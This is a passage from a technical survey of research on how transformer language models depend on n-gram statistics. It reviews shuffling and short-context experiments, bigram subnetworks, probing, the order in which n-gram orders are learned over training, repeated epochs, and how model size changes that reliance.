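O'Connor and Andreas found that shuffling the context while keeping runs of three words intact preserved a good deal of the information that a full shuffle destroyed, especially at long range. These trigrams come from the context, so the transformers could make some use of n-gram statistics in the text they were reading. Deleting every word except the nouns removed less than 15% of the information, so much of it also lay in which words had appeared. The total information at stake was small, since lengthening the context from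 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. Because the experiments left the nearest tokens alone, they can't show whether a transformer predicts mostly from the last few words.

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, again shortened the context given to trained models, this time three transformers with seven or eight billion parameters (LLaMA-3, Mistral and Qwen2). They looked for the shortest stretch of recent text from which the model ranked the correct token first, with a probability at least 0.2 above the second choice. For 75–80% of sampled positions, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough, even in government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of six to seven thousand tokens.

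The experiment's design favours finding short-range prediction, so this result is weaker support for it than it sounds. Vakilian and colleagues kept only positions where the model was already correct and confident, which leaves out most of the difficult words. The shortest context they tried was 32 tokens, so they can't distinguish a model that needs all 32 from one that needs only four, as a 5-gram model does.

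The first choice can also stay correct while the rest of the prediction changes. Vakilian and colleagues therefore ran a second version that compares whole predictions using the Jensen–Shannon distance. This is the square root of the average KL divergence of the two predictions from their midpoint, and unlike KL divergence it is never infinite. The two predictions for "She opened the" in the last section are about 0.22 apart by this measure, using natural logarithms. With a limit of 0.2 on this distance, most predictions still settled after a short stretch of text, though fewer than before. With a limit of 0.1, the pattern flattened, and in the shorter documents many positions needed either very little text or nearly all of it.

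Language models still make some use of distant text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) measured how many bits a language model needs to encode each character, given more and more preceding text. In many cases the number was still falling at about 10,000 characters. The paper also found, without using any model, small but significant correlations between characters that far apart in the texts themselves. The average number of bits can keep falling even if only a minority of words depend on distant text.

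Scrambling can also show where in a network short sequences matter. In *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021) shuffled sentences in blocks of one to seven words and gave them to BERT, a transformer that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. They measured how far each sentence's representation moved from the original at each layer. Shuffling single words distorted the early layers, while shuffling longer blocks distorted only the deeper ones. Untrained networks showed no such pattern. BERT's early layers therefore seem to process short sequences and its later layers longer ones. But the study measured representations, so it doesn't show how much BERT's predictions depend on the short sequences processed in the early layers.

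### Testing on text that has only n-gram statistics

Changing the statistics of the test text is a more direct way to test dependence on n-grams. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) proposed two criteria for saying that a network uses only low-order statistics, meaning simple ones such as averages and correlations between pairs. Changing the low-order statistics of an example from class A to match class B should make the network treat it as a B, and deleting all the higher-order information should not make the network perform worse.

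They developed both criteria on image classifiers. To test the first, they shifted the pixel averages and pairwise correlations of airplane photographs, for example, to match those of birds, while changing each image as little as possible. At their peak, ConvNeXt networks assigned over 40% of the edited images to the target class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. This is direct evidence of dependence, because changing the statistics shifted the predictions to match. Belrose and colleagues ran this test only on images, and it has no obvious equivalent for text because next-word prediction has no classes to swap.

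The second criterion does carry over to text. We can remove everything but bigram statistics by generating text with a bigram model, which samples each token according to how often it follows the previous token in the corpus. The generated text has the corpus's bigram frequencies and is otherwise as random as possible.

The toy corpus from the first section ("I am Sam", "Sam I am", "I do not like green eggs and ham") shows why this is a useful test. A bigram model with those counts produces "Sam I am Sam I do not like green eggs and ham" about once in 108 sentences. Every adjacent pair of words in it occurs in the corpus. But a trigram model gives the sentence a probability of zero, because in the corpus "am Sam" always ends a sentence and "Sam I" is always followed by "am". The trigram model has learned patterns that hold in the corpus but not in this text, so it predicts the text worse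 than the bigram model does. A neural network that uses longer contexts should also do worse, though by less.

Belrose and colleagues generated sequences of 2,049 tokens from unigram and bigram models of the Pile and measured the loss of the Pythia transformers on them. The lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the text, 2.89 bits per byte for the unigram sequences and 2.04 for the bigram ones. A network with a loss close to 2.04 on the bigram sequences is predicting as a bigram model would, while a much higher loss means that it is using something besides bigrams that makes its predictions worse. The Pythia models' loss on this text was lowest early in training and then rose.

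Later in training, the larger models improved on bigram text again. A sequence of 2,049 tokens is long enough for a model to learn from the sequence itself what kind of text it is reading. Belrose and colleagues measured the loss of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model at each position and found that, late in training, it fell as the sequence went on, which suggests that the model was using in-context statistics. A low loss on bigram text can therefore come from bigram statistics learned during training or from patterns learned from the sequence, and a single average over the sequence doesn't separate the two.

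A high loss on this test is also more informative than a low one. It is good evidence that a network uses more than bigrams, although the network may use bigrams as well. A low loss shows only that the network can do without higher-order information when the text has none, and the network may still use such information in ordinary prose.

### Why n-gram frequencies count as low-order statistics

For images, "low-order statistics" means the low-order moments of the pixel values. The first-order moments are the average values of single pixels, and the second-order moments are the averages of products of two pixels, which determine the correlations between them. Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent statistics for text.

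The proof starts by turning words into numbers with a one-hot encoding, which has one slot for every vocabulary word at every position and puts a 1 in the slots that apply and a 0 elsewhere. With a vocabulary of "apple" and "pear", the three-word sequence "apple apple pear" becomes (1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1). The second slot is 1 when the first word is "pear", and the fifth is 1 when the third word is "apple". The product of these two slots is 1 only when both things are true, so its average over many sequences is the probability that they are both true:

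$$\mathbb{E}[x_2 \, x_5] = P(\text{first word is "pear" and third word is "apple"})$$

Suppose a dataset contains "apple apple pear" twice, "pear pear apple" once and "pear apple pear" once. The product of the slots for "pear" in first position and "apple" in third is 1 only for "pear pear apple", so the moment is 1/4, which is also how often "pear" comes first and "apple" third. Each slot is 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing. Every moment is therefore the frequency of some combination of words at particular positions, and every such frequency is a moment. Single-word frequencies correspond to the average brightness of a pixel, and pair frequencies correspond to correlations between pixels.

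A second theorem extends this to embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks convert tokens into. Because this conversion is linear, two collections of text with the same n-gram statistics up to order k also have the same moments up to order k after the conversion.

An ordinary bigram model keeps only adjacent pairs of words, but the theorem's n-grams also include words with gaps between them, such as "the" followed two places later by "dog". Belrose and colleagues left the gapped ones out of their experiments because counting them would have taken too much memory. Their bigram text therefore matches only some of the Pile's second-order statistics, and a network that uses gapped pairs would count as using something more complex.

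### Removing the part of a network that predicts bigrams

Both of these methods leave the network unchanged. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen searched trained transformers for a small set of parameters that could make bigram predictions on their own, and then removed those parameters.

They froze the parameters and gave each one a switch, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. They then trained only the switches, while gradually pushing each of them towards fully on or fully off. The quantity to minimise was:

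$$\text{Loss}(M) = \text{CrossEntropy}(P_{\text{bigram}}, \text{Model}_M) + \lambda \frac{\|M\|_1}{|M|}$$

M is the set of switches. The first term is small when the network with the switches applied predicts like a bigram model. The second term is the average value of the switches, so it penalizes keeping parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search left out the embeddings, which were always kept.

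Chang and Bergen scored each subnetwork by correlating its surprisal (negative log-probability) for each token with the bigram model's. In all eight models, from 70 million to a billion parameters, the best subnetwork reached a correlation above 0.95. The correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had around 10 million parameters, whatever the size of the full model. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork of about 1.4 million parameters, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, reached 0.959, compared with 0.63 for the full model. Most of the subnetwork's parameters were in the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token separately, and the largest share was in the first layer.

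Finding a bigram subnetwork in a trained model is weak evidence that the model uses it. Chang and Bergen ran the same search on a Pythia model with trained embeddings but random numbers in its layers. With no penalty on subnetwork size, the search still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, against 0.987 in the fully trained model. When the embeddings were random too, the correlation was 0.896. Without the penalty, the search keeps roughly half of the parameters, and it can evidently assemble a bigram predictor from hundreds of millions of random numbers.

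The removal experiment gives stronger evidence of dependence. Chang and Bergen switched off only the bigram subnetwork and measured the loss on 1.2 million held-out tokens. The loss rose dramatically, and the model's text became repetitions of one common token. Switching off a random set of parameters of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. They also searched for the small set of parameters that best reproduced the full model's predictions, without reference to bigrams. Removing that set damaged the model about as much as removing the bigram subnetwork, and sometimes less, even though the set was slightly larger. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, the two sets overlapped 15 times more than expected by chance.

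The transformers therefore depend on these parameters, but it is less clear whether they depend on *bigram predictions*. If removing the parameters had taken away only knowledge of word pairs, the model should still have been able to use the rest of the context, and its text would have been poor but not a single repeated token. The parameters probably have a broader function. Chang and Bergen found that the first layer sharply changes each token's representation, from one that resembles the current token to one closer to the prediction of the next token. The bigram subnetwork reproduces much of this change, which later layers may need for every kind of prediction. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full models make a bigram prediction as an intermediate step, and they allow that other sets of parameters might serve the same function.

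### Reading word frequency and word association from the network

Researchers can also look for n-gram quantities in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a text. The usual tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations fitted to predict a given quantity. If a probe can predict how common a token is from the activations at that token, the network represents token frequency in some form.

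A bigram probability mixes two things, however. A word may be likely after "I" because it is common everywhere or because it goes with "I" in particular. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, separated them with an identity:

$$\log P(w \mid v) = \log P(w) + \text{PMI}(w; v)$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of how many times more likely w becomes after v. In the toy corpus, "am" has a probability of 2/3 after "I" and 2/17 overall, so "I" makes it 17/3 times more likely. "Do" has a probability of 1/3 after "I" and 1/17 overall, so "I" makes it 17/3 times more likely too. The two words are equally associated with "I", and "am" has the higher bigram probability only because it is more common. The same step works for trigrams, where the association term measures what the word two places back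 adds.

Wang and colleagues fitted probes for these quantities to two Pythia models, using counts from a Wikipedia corpus, and tested them on n-grams that they had kept out of the fitting. The share of the variation that the best layer's probe accounted for at the end of training was:

| Quantity | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Pythia, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency (unigram log-probability) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
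| Bigram log-probability | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Bigram association alone | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Trigram log-probability | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trigram association alone | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The probes recovered little of what is specific to trigrams. Without the association rows, trigram probabilities would seem easy to read from the activations, mostly because the probes can recover the lower-order parts. The network may still store trigram knowledge in a form that a weighted sum can't extract, so a low figure here doesn't mean that the knowledge is missing.

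A probe also doesn't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds. Wang and colleagues compared the models' predictions with unigram frequencies during training. The predictions came closest to those frequencies within the first few hundred steps and then moved away, but the probes could still recover word frequency almost as well as before. So a network can keep information about n-grams while its predictions agree less and less with n-gram statistics.

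Wang and colleagues tied their probes more closely to the training process by measuring how sensitive the loss is to changes along the direction that a probe reads. Imagine an activation with 1,000 numbers. A random direction would account for about 0.1% of the loss's squared sensitivity to small changes in those numbers. If the word-frequency direction accounts for 0.8%, its share is eight times what chance would give, which is a score of 3 on a base-two logarithmic scale. Concept Energy is this score minus the score of a control probe fitted to randomly assigned values. From step 64 onwards in the billion-parameter model, Concept Energy was positive in 98% of the measurements for word frequency, but in only 62% for trigram association.

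Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a quantity, partly because a probe's direction may also encode information correlated with that quantity. A test of dependence would have to erase the direction and measure how the predictions change. They cite earlier work by Elazar and colleagues that did this for other kinds of linguistic information.

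## How does reliance on n-grams change over training steps and epochs?

A transformer starts training with random parameters and gives every token about the same probability. Its predictions soon resemble a unigram model's, then a bigram model's, then those of higher-order n-gram models, becoming less like the lower-order models as they approach the higher-order ones. Several teams have found this order by comparing checkpoints from different points in training. Researchers have several competing explanations for why the low orders come first. There is much less evidence about what happens when a model trains on the same text many times.

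### Agreement peaks one order at a time

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on web text five times, each with a different seed and data order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run over a million parameter updates (steps). At each checkpoint, they correlated the model's surprisals on the same million held-out tokens with those of n-gram models built from the training corpus. These correlations measure only how closely the models' predictions agree. The correlation with the unigram model peaked after about 1,000 steps, followed by those with the bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order.

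The models' generated text went through similar stages. Chang and colleagues had the checkpoints continue 100 snippets of held-out text. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the generated tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first", and one continued "This is" with "a few of the first of the same of the world's". Each pair of neighbouring words is ordinary English, but the whole is nonsense, much like text from a bigram model. By step 10,000 most sentences made sense, though 10.8% of the continuations still repeated some three-word phrase at least three times, falling to 4.7% by the end of training. The sampling temperature of 0.3 exaggerates the repetition, because a low temperature makes a model pick its most likely tokens most of the time.

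The five runs were most alike almost exactly when they were closest to the unigram model. They drifted apart slightly until they neared the 5-gram model, then grew more alike until the end of training. This is probably because a corpus has only one set of word frequencies for all five runs to match, but there are many ways to combine evidence from longer contexts.

The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on single tokens often fell and then rose again. One possible cause is the succession of n-gram stages. Suppose a text contains "the United States of the 1950s". A unigram-like model gives the second "the" a fair probability because "the" is common everywhere. A model that has learned what usually follows "the United States of" gives it almost none, so its surprisal at that word rises even as its predictions improve overall. These rises and falls are systematic. A typical token's loss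 curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were.

### Three phases

The regression of Michaelov and colleagues separates the effect of 5-gram scores from the effect of word frequency. Every model they tested went through the same three phases:

| Phase | Effect of word frequency | Effect of the 5-gram score | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
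| 1 | rises sharply from about zero to its peak | stays near zero or dips below it | rises to a peak between 0.86 and 0.98 |
| 2 | falls | rises sharply | falls sharply |
| 3 | levels off, above zero | levels off | levels off, never below 0.5 |

In the first phase, the 5-gram score has no positive effect of its own, so any raw correlation with 5-grams comes from word frequency and the context similarity that rises with it.

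After the first phase, the fit dropped most in the largest Pythia models, which also began to beat the smaller ones on standard benchmarks in the third phase. Michaelov and colleagues take this as a sign that the large models had started to use more complex cues.

Word frequency still had an effect at the end of training, when the models gave common words more probability than their 5-gram scores warranted. This fits the probing results in the last section, where word frequency could still be read from the activations long after the predictions had moved away from it. Michaelov and colleagues also point to Chang and Bergen's finding that bigram subnetworks persist through training, although they become less distinct.

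These phases are so regular that the paper suggests models may be unable to avoid them. Michaelov and colleagues are more cautious in their poster for the same study, where they ask whether models must follow this path and whether learning 5-grams is necessary before benchmark scores can rise. They can't answer either question from their data, because all their models took the same path.

### Moving away from the low orders

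Tests on artificial text also show models moving away from low-order n-grams. On text that Belrose and colleagues generated from unigram and bigram statistics, the Pythia models' loss fell until somewhere between step 64 and step 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. It began to rise earlier on unigram text than on bigram text. The rise is some evidence that the models had come to depend on longer contexts.

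The second fall probably comes from in-context statistics rather than from the model relying on corpus bigrams again. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, loss was already falling from earlier to later tokens of a unigram sequence at step 1,000, but it did so in a bigram sequence only after step 8,000.

On text sampled from trigram and 4-gram models, the loss never rose, though the trigram loss levelled off at about the time the lower-order losses were rising. Belrose and colleagues repeated the test on small Pythia models with a much longer warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which updates gradually get larger. This did not consistently change the shape of the curves, so the usual warm-up is unlikely to be the cause of the rise and fall.

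Nguyen traced the same change by measuring, at each checkpoint of the 160-million-parameter transformer, the average distance between its predictions and those of the closest rule that keeps, drops or marginalises tokens, for different limits on context length. The distances fell early in training. They later rose again for rules with up to four tokens of context, while for rules with six or seven tokens they kept falling to the end. The closest rules also became better at predicting the actual next word in the stories, even at context lengths where the distance had stopped falling. The transformer's predictions were therefore moving towards more useful rules, and some of the remaining distance was probably due to the transformer predicting better than any of them.

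### How many times did these models read their corpora?

Training length in steps says little about repetition, because a step can cover thirty thousand tokens or two million. The number of epochs follows from the number of steps, the tokens per step and the size of the corpus:

| Models | Steps | Tokens per step | Tokens processed | Tokens in the corpus | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, on the Pile | 143,000 | about 2 million | about 290 billion | about 300 billion | about 1 |
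| Open-GPT2, on OpenWebText | 400,000 | 0.52 million | 210 billion | about 9 billion | about 23 |
| Parc, on OpenWebText | 4,000 | 0.52 million | 2.1 billion | about 9 billion | about a quarter |
| GPT-2, five runs on web text | 1 million | 33,000 | 33 billion | 5.1 billion | about 6 |
| Transformer of 160 million parameters, on TinyStories | about 7,300 | 262,000 | 1.9 billion | 480 million | 4 |
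| Transformer of 1.4 billion parameters, on TinyStories | about 18,300 | 262,000 | 4.8 billion | 480 million | 10 |

The size of OpenWebText is the least certain entry. The dataset contains about 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 9 billion tokens at a little over four bytes per token.

The low-order stages end long before the first pass through the data does. In Chang and colleagues' runs, agreement with unigrams peaked after 33 million tokens, less than 1% of the way through the corpus. The Pythia models performed best on unigram and bigram text after training on less than 0.2% of the Pile. The Parc models went through all three phases in a quarter of a pass. So the order in which models learn n-grams doesn't depend on seeing the same documents repeatedly.

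Different models don't reach the stages after the same number of steps or tokens. The OpenWebText models generally entered each stage in fewer steps than the Pythia models, although each of their steps covered a quarter as many tokens. But the GPT-2 runs, which used far fewer tokens per step than either, needed about 1,000 steps to reach their unigram peak. Differences in model size, learning rate and batch size presumably all matter, and no study has separated their effects.

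There is even less evidence on epochs. The Open-GPT2 models trained on their corpus more than twenty times and the Pythia models trained on theirs once, and both showed the same three phases with a stable ending. This suggests that repetition doesn't dramatically change agreement on unseen sentences, but the comparison is weak because the two families also differ in corpus, size and tokenizer. A proper test would train two copies of a model for the same number of steps, one on fresh text throughout and the other repeatedly on a smaller corpus, but none of these studies did that.

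We can partly predict what such a test would find from n-gram counts. A second pass through a corpus doubles every count but leaves the ratios between counts unchanged. It therefore adds no information about what follows a short, common n-gram such as "of the", which the model has already seen many times. But it repeats each thirty-word passage that occurs only once in the corpus, with the same continuation, so extra passes reward the model for memorising long n-grams.

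### Ten passes over the same stories

Nguyen's largest TinyStories run shows roughly this effect. Nguyen trained the 1.4-billion-parameter transformer for ten epochs to make it overfit, meaning that its loss kept falling on the training stories while rising on held-out ones. At each stage, Nguyen also measured the model's loss when it could read only the last n tokens, for n from one to seven.

With two or more tokens of context, these short-context losses stayed close together on training and held-out stories, unlike the full model's, and both eventually rose. So the model was getting worse at predicting from short contexts even on the text it was memorising. Nguyen's explanation is that an overfitting model uses its capacity to memorise long contexts and loses some of its ability to predict from shorter ones. On a new story, the long context is unfamiliar, so the model has only the shorter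 ones to predict from.

Nguyen bases a stopping rule on this, in which training ends when the model's loss on short pieces of its own training text starts to rise. The rule needs no held-out text, unlike the usual method of comparing training loss with loss on text the model has never seen.

Cutting a model's context can make its predictions worse just because the shortened input is unfamiliar, as the LSTM experiments in the last section showed. This is less of a concern here because Nguyen cut the corpus into training sequences of 2,048 tokens, most of which start in the middle of a story. Each sequence has one position with a single token of context, one with two tokens, and so on. The model was therefore trained on over 200,000 contexts of each short length per epoch, though this is a tiny number compared with the corpus's 480 million tokens.

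The short-context loss could also have risen because of overconfidence rather than forgetting. Given "She climbed", a model that has memorised many stories might assign high probability to the continuation from one of them. If that continuation is usually wrong, the loss goes up, even if the model could still have reproduced the corpus frequencies. Nguyen's measurements don't separate overconfidence from forgetting, but the difference hardly matters for the stopping rule, since either would be a bad sign.

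In Nguyen's experiment, the sign of overfitting is that the model does worse when it can read only a short context. A growing distance from n-gram predictions is not a sign of overfitting, because a model's ordinary predictions also move away from low-order rules in healthy training, as the 160-million-parameter transformer's did. The evidence for Nguyen's rule comes from one model and one corpus of simple synthetic stories, and it is the only direct evidence here on how training for many epochs affects n-gram knowledge.

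### Why the low orders come first

The loss formula in the first section partly explains how reliance on n-grams changes during training, because it weights each context by its count. A unigram model's context is empty, so it occurs at every position in the corpus. Every position therefore trains the network towards the right word frequencies, while only the positions after "of" train it to predict the word that follows "of".

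Belrose and colleagues give a more general argument. They expand a network's average loss around the average input, μ:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)] + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i,j,k} L_{ijk}\,\mathbb{E}[(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)(x_k-\mu_k)] + \ldots$$

The factors $L_{ij}$ and $L_{ijk}$ are derivatives that measure how the loss responds when two or three input numbers change together. If the input is one-hot encoded text, the first term depends only on how often each word occurs, the second also on pairs of words and the third also on triples. The fractions in front shrink quickly (the next is 1/24). The averages shrink too, because a pair of words can't be more common than either of its words. There are many more triples than pairs, but Belrose and colleagues expect this growth to roughly cancel the shrinking averages, so that the fractions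 determine the relative size of the terms. The low-order terms should therefore make up most of the loss at the start of training, and the network should be able to reduce its loss most by getting them right. Belrose and colleagues offer this argument as an intuition, not a proof.

Neither argument explains why a network might *stay* at a low order for a while. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, studied this mathematically. In their task, an n-gram model with new, random probabilities generates each sequence, so the transformer has to estimate the probabilities from the sequence it is reading. The result is therefore about in-context n-grams. They start from the gradient, which tells the training procedure how to adjust each parameter:

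$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_w \big(P_\theta(w \mid x) - P(w \mid x)\big)\, \frac{\partial \log P_\theta(w \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right]$$

The first factor is the network's error on each possible next token w, and the second measures how a small change in the parameter θᵢ would alter the prediction. In the toy corpus from the first section, the whole expression can be zero even though the errors are not. Given all the preceding words in the sentence, "am" follows the three occurrences of "I" with probability 1/2, 1/2 and 1. A bigram predictor assigns it 2/3 each time, so its errors are +1/6, +1/6 and −1/3, which add up to zero. Any small change that affects all three predictions equally does as much harm as good. The network can improve only by treating "I" differently after "Sam", and if no small change to its parameters has that effect, the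 gradient is zero.

Varre and colleagues proved this for any next-token predictor whose predictions are exactly right given the last few tokens, provided that its response to small parameter changes also depends only on those tokens. They then constructed parameter settings that make a simplified two-layer transformer, with attention but no feed-forward parts, act as a unigram model, a bigram model and so on up to the true order. At each of these settings, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the sequences and the parameters grow without limit. Training can get stuck at such "near-stationary" points for a long time. In an experiment with 4-gram sequences, the test loss fell in steps, and its plateaus matched the losses of the unigram, bigram, trigram and 4-gram estimators.

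The proof shows that these points exist, and the experiment shows that training passed close to them in a very simple setting. In models of real text, overall loss falls smoothly without clear plateaus, possibly because the models learn different contexts at different times and the pauses average out. In large models, the gradient also probably favors using longer contexts at least a little, so the theory better explains why learning to use them is delayed than why it would stop.

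Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, found stages in training on a richer artificial language. Parley generated sentences from a random grammar with three layers of rules, where each rule replaces a symbol with two or three others. GPT-2-style transformers were trained to predict only the last token of each sentence. Every training step used new sentences, so there were no epochs. The test sentences consisted entirely of triples.

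Parley calculated the loss to expect at each stage. With eight possible tokens, guessing gives a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. If the transformer knows the two tokens before the last and knows that all three form a triple, the grammar leaves about two candidates, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. But early in training the transformer can't tell whether the last three tokens are a triple, or a pair that happens to follow some other token. Two more candidates then come into play, and sometimes they overlap with the first two, so the expected loss is:

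$$\ln 2 + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \ln 2 \approx 1.21$$

The transformers' loss settled at about this value in the first stage. In the next stage they also recognised the preceding triple, which was enough to show that the last three tokens formed one too, and the loss fell to the plain trigram value. They used the deeper rules only later. Linear probes could read the grammar's hidden symbols from the activations at the stage when the predictions began to depend on them. Parley's checkpoints for the four stages come from steps 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152, so each stage took far longer to reach than the one before.

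Parley's experiment shows that a transformer can pass through a trigram stage without training on any sentence twice. Transformers may not learn in this order on other kinds of data, because Parley chose the grammar so that the correlations between the last token and the hidden symbols weaken with depth, which makes nearby tokens the easiest to learn from.

### Predicting when a model learns a fact

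If models learn low-order statistics first, they should learn facts that show up in those statistics earlier than facts that don't. Picozzi (2026) tested this in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, pairing the right answer to each fact with a wrong one, such as "Paris" and "Lyon" for the capital of France. Before training, Picozzi measured how strongly the corpus's unigram, bigram and trigram statistics favoured the right answer. A model counted as having learned a fact at the first step after which it kept giving the right answer a clear advantage.

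A formula fitted on other facts used these corpus margins to predict how the models' preferences developed during training. The predictions explained 78–79% of the variation in Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The predicted learning time was typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

That result is a correlation between the corpus and the models' behaviour, but Picozzi also tested dependence with a randomised experiment. In an artificial language, the experiment randomly assigned otherwise identical facts either "shallow" evidence, which appears in low-order statistics, or "deep" evidence, which only a longer context reveals. Among the facts that the models learned early, those with deep evidence took about 4.3 times as many steps to learn as those with shallow evidence. In a further experiment with three transformer designs and two languages, the ratio was between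 1.75 and 2.86. The models' predictions started to shift at about the same time for both kinds of fact, but a lasting preference for the right answer came later for facts with deep evidence.

### Do low orders come first only because they are frequent?

A simpler explanation fits the evidence so far. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest that networks may just learn whatever occurs disproportionately often in their data, and that low-order patterns happen to be frequent in nature or in the data people collect. On this view, networks have no inherent bias towards short contexts.

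The two explanations are hard to separate for n-grams because a long sequence can never be more frequent than the shorter sequences inside it: "I am Sam" can't occur more often than "I am". A preference for frequent patterns would therefore produce much the same order of learning as a preference for short ones. The explanations would make different predictions for a long passage that occurs thousands of times, such as the text of a software licence, and a short phrase that occurs three times. If frequency determines the order, the model should learn the licence first.

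Chang and colleagues found that models learn frequent tokens earlier, and that this effect is stronger when the token's n-gram probability is also high. For a given token, shorter and more frequent contexts made learning only marginally quicker. Picozzi's experiment is the best evidence that n-gram order matters separately from frequency, since it held the facts equal and varied only the depth of the evidence. Even there, the particular context that decides the answer may occur less often when it is longer, so part of the delay could still be an effect of frequency. Frequency probably explains a large share of the effect of n-gram order, but this doesn't change the observed sequence of learning.

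Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, seem at first to contradict the whole sequence, because they conclude that transformers learn the most abstract, "global" patterns first and the local ones last. Their artificial language has four categories of 40 tokens each, called M, N, P and Q, and every sentence contains one token from each, in that order. The later categories split into halves and then quarters, so a P token from one quarter is followed only by one of the ten Q tokens in the matching quarter. They trained 100 tiny transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and four numbers to represent each token, and tracked how much probability the models gave to the right category, half and quarter of Q. The models learned the whole category first, then the half, then the quarter. In a separate run,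 these levels appeared by about steps 24,000, 69,000 and 134,000.

But "local" here refers to a narrow set of words rather than a short context. The P token just before the gap determines the right quarter of Q, so a bigram model would get all three levels right from the start. The experiment varies how broad the categories are while keeping the n-gram order fixed. When the researchers rearranged the first three categories, the models still learned the broad patterns first. In some of those versions the quarter depended on a more distant token, so models that learn shorter n-grams first would also learn it last.

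Frequency also explains this result. A Q token follows in every sentence, the right half of Q follows in half of them for any given P group, and any particular quarter follows in only a quarter of them, so the broadest pattern is also the most common. Model size matters too, because a network with four numbers per token can hardly avoid grouping tokens together at first.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott give evidence against the idea that a network in its bigram stage learns something like a table of word pairs. At step 15,000, one model's top 40 predictions after a certain P token were all Q tokens, and 30 of those had never followed that P token in training. A table of counts would have given all 30 a probability of zero, but the model ranked some of them above tokens that had followed it.

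## Do models with more parameters rely less on n-grams?

Larger models' predictions are less similar to unigram and bigram predictions than smaller models' are, but about equally close to 5-gram predictions. Larger models also store more n-grams, and in some tests they are more likely to finish a familiar phrase when the prompt asks for something else. Larger models usually have lower loss, which probably explains part of their lower agreement with unigrams and bigrams. A small model that trains for longer can move just as far from bigrams.

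### Agreement at ten sizes

The Pythia models suit this comparison because all ten sizes trained on the same corpus for the same number of steps. Michaelov and colleagues found that the small models' final correlations with 5-gram scores were as high or almost as high as the large models'. Correlations with lower-order n-gram scores peaked and then fell, and they fell further in the large models.

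Although the small and large models had similar correlations with 5-grams, the regression shows a difference between them. At the end of training, word frequency had a larger effect of its own in the small models, and the 5-gram score had a larger effect in the large ones. Some of a small model's correlation with 5-grams presumably comes just from favouring common words.

The regression also explained less of the largest models' behavior, as the last section showed, while its fit stabilized in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may rely on short n-grams because they lack the capacity for anything better, while large models can use longer contexts more.

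By contrast, the study of cloze probabilities from the first section found a clearly lower correlation for 5-grams in the larger of two Pythia models, possibly because it took its counts from Wikipedia, which is much smaller than the Pile and lacks many more 5-grams. Its 5-gram scores may therefore often have relied on shorter contexts, which would make them behave more like low-order scores, which larger models match less closely.

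Size also affects when a model goes through the three phases of training, but not in a consistent direction. Larger Pythia models generally went through them earlier than smaller ones, while the Open-GPT2 model with 345 million parameters went through them later than the one with 117 million. The Open-GPT2 comparison has only two sizes, and the timing in both families is rough because most checkpoints are about twice as far into training as the one before. But if models of different sizes go through the same phases at different speeds, a comparison at the same training step may compare them in different phases.

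### Size or loss?

Nguyen compared transformers of 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each trained for a single epoch. Loss on held-out text fell with size, from 1.43 to 1.28 to 1.22 on TinyStories and from 2.63 to 2.43 to 2.26 on Wikipedia. Agreement with the closest n-gram rule barely changed. With up to seven tokens of context, the closest rule's top prediction matched the transformer's 77.9% of the time for the smallest model on TinyStories and 78.2% for the largest, compared with 63.8% and 65.0% on Wikipedia.

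The average variational distance to the closest rule depends on how much context the rules can use:

| Context available to the rules | TinyStories, 160 million | TinyStories, 1.4 billion | Wikipedia, 160 million | Wikipedia, 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.692 | 0.718 | 0.737 | 0.768 |
| 3 tokens | 0.460 | 0.486 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| 5 tokens | 0.347 | 0.359 | 0.445 | 0.446 |
| 7 tokens | 0.275 | 0.274 | 0.397 | 0.388 |

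In the first row, where the only rules are the unigram and bigram estimates, the large transformers are further from the rules than the small ones are. The gap closes as the rules get more context, and at seven tokens the large transformers are as close as the small ones or slightly closer. The Pythia models follow much the same pattern, though they were tested with a different measure and different corpora. But when Nguyen measured distance by the largest single difference in probability, the large transformers were further away at every context length.

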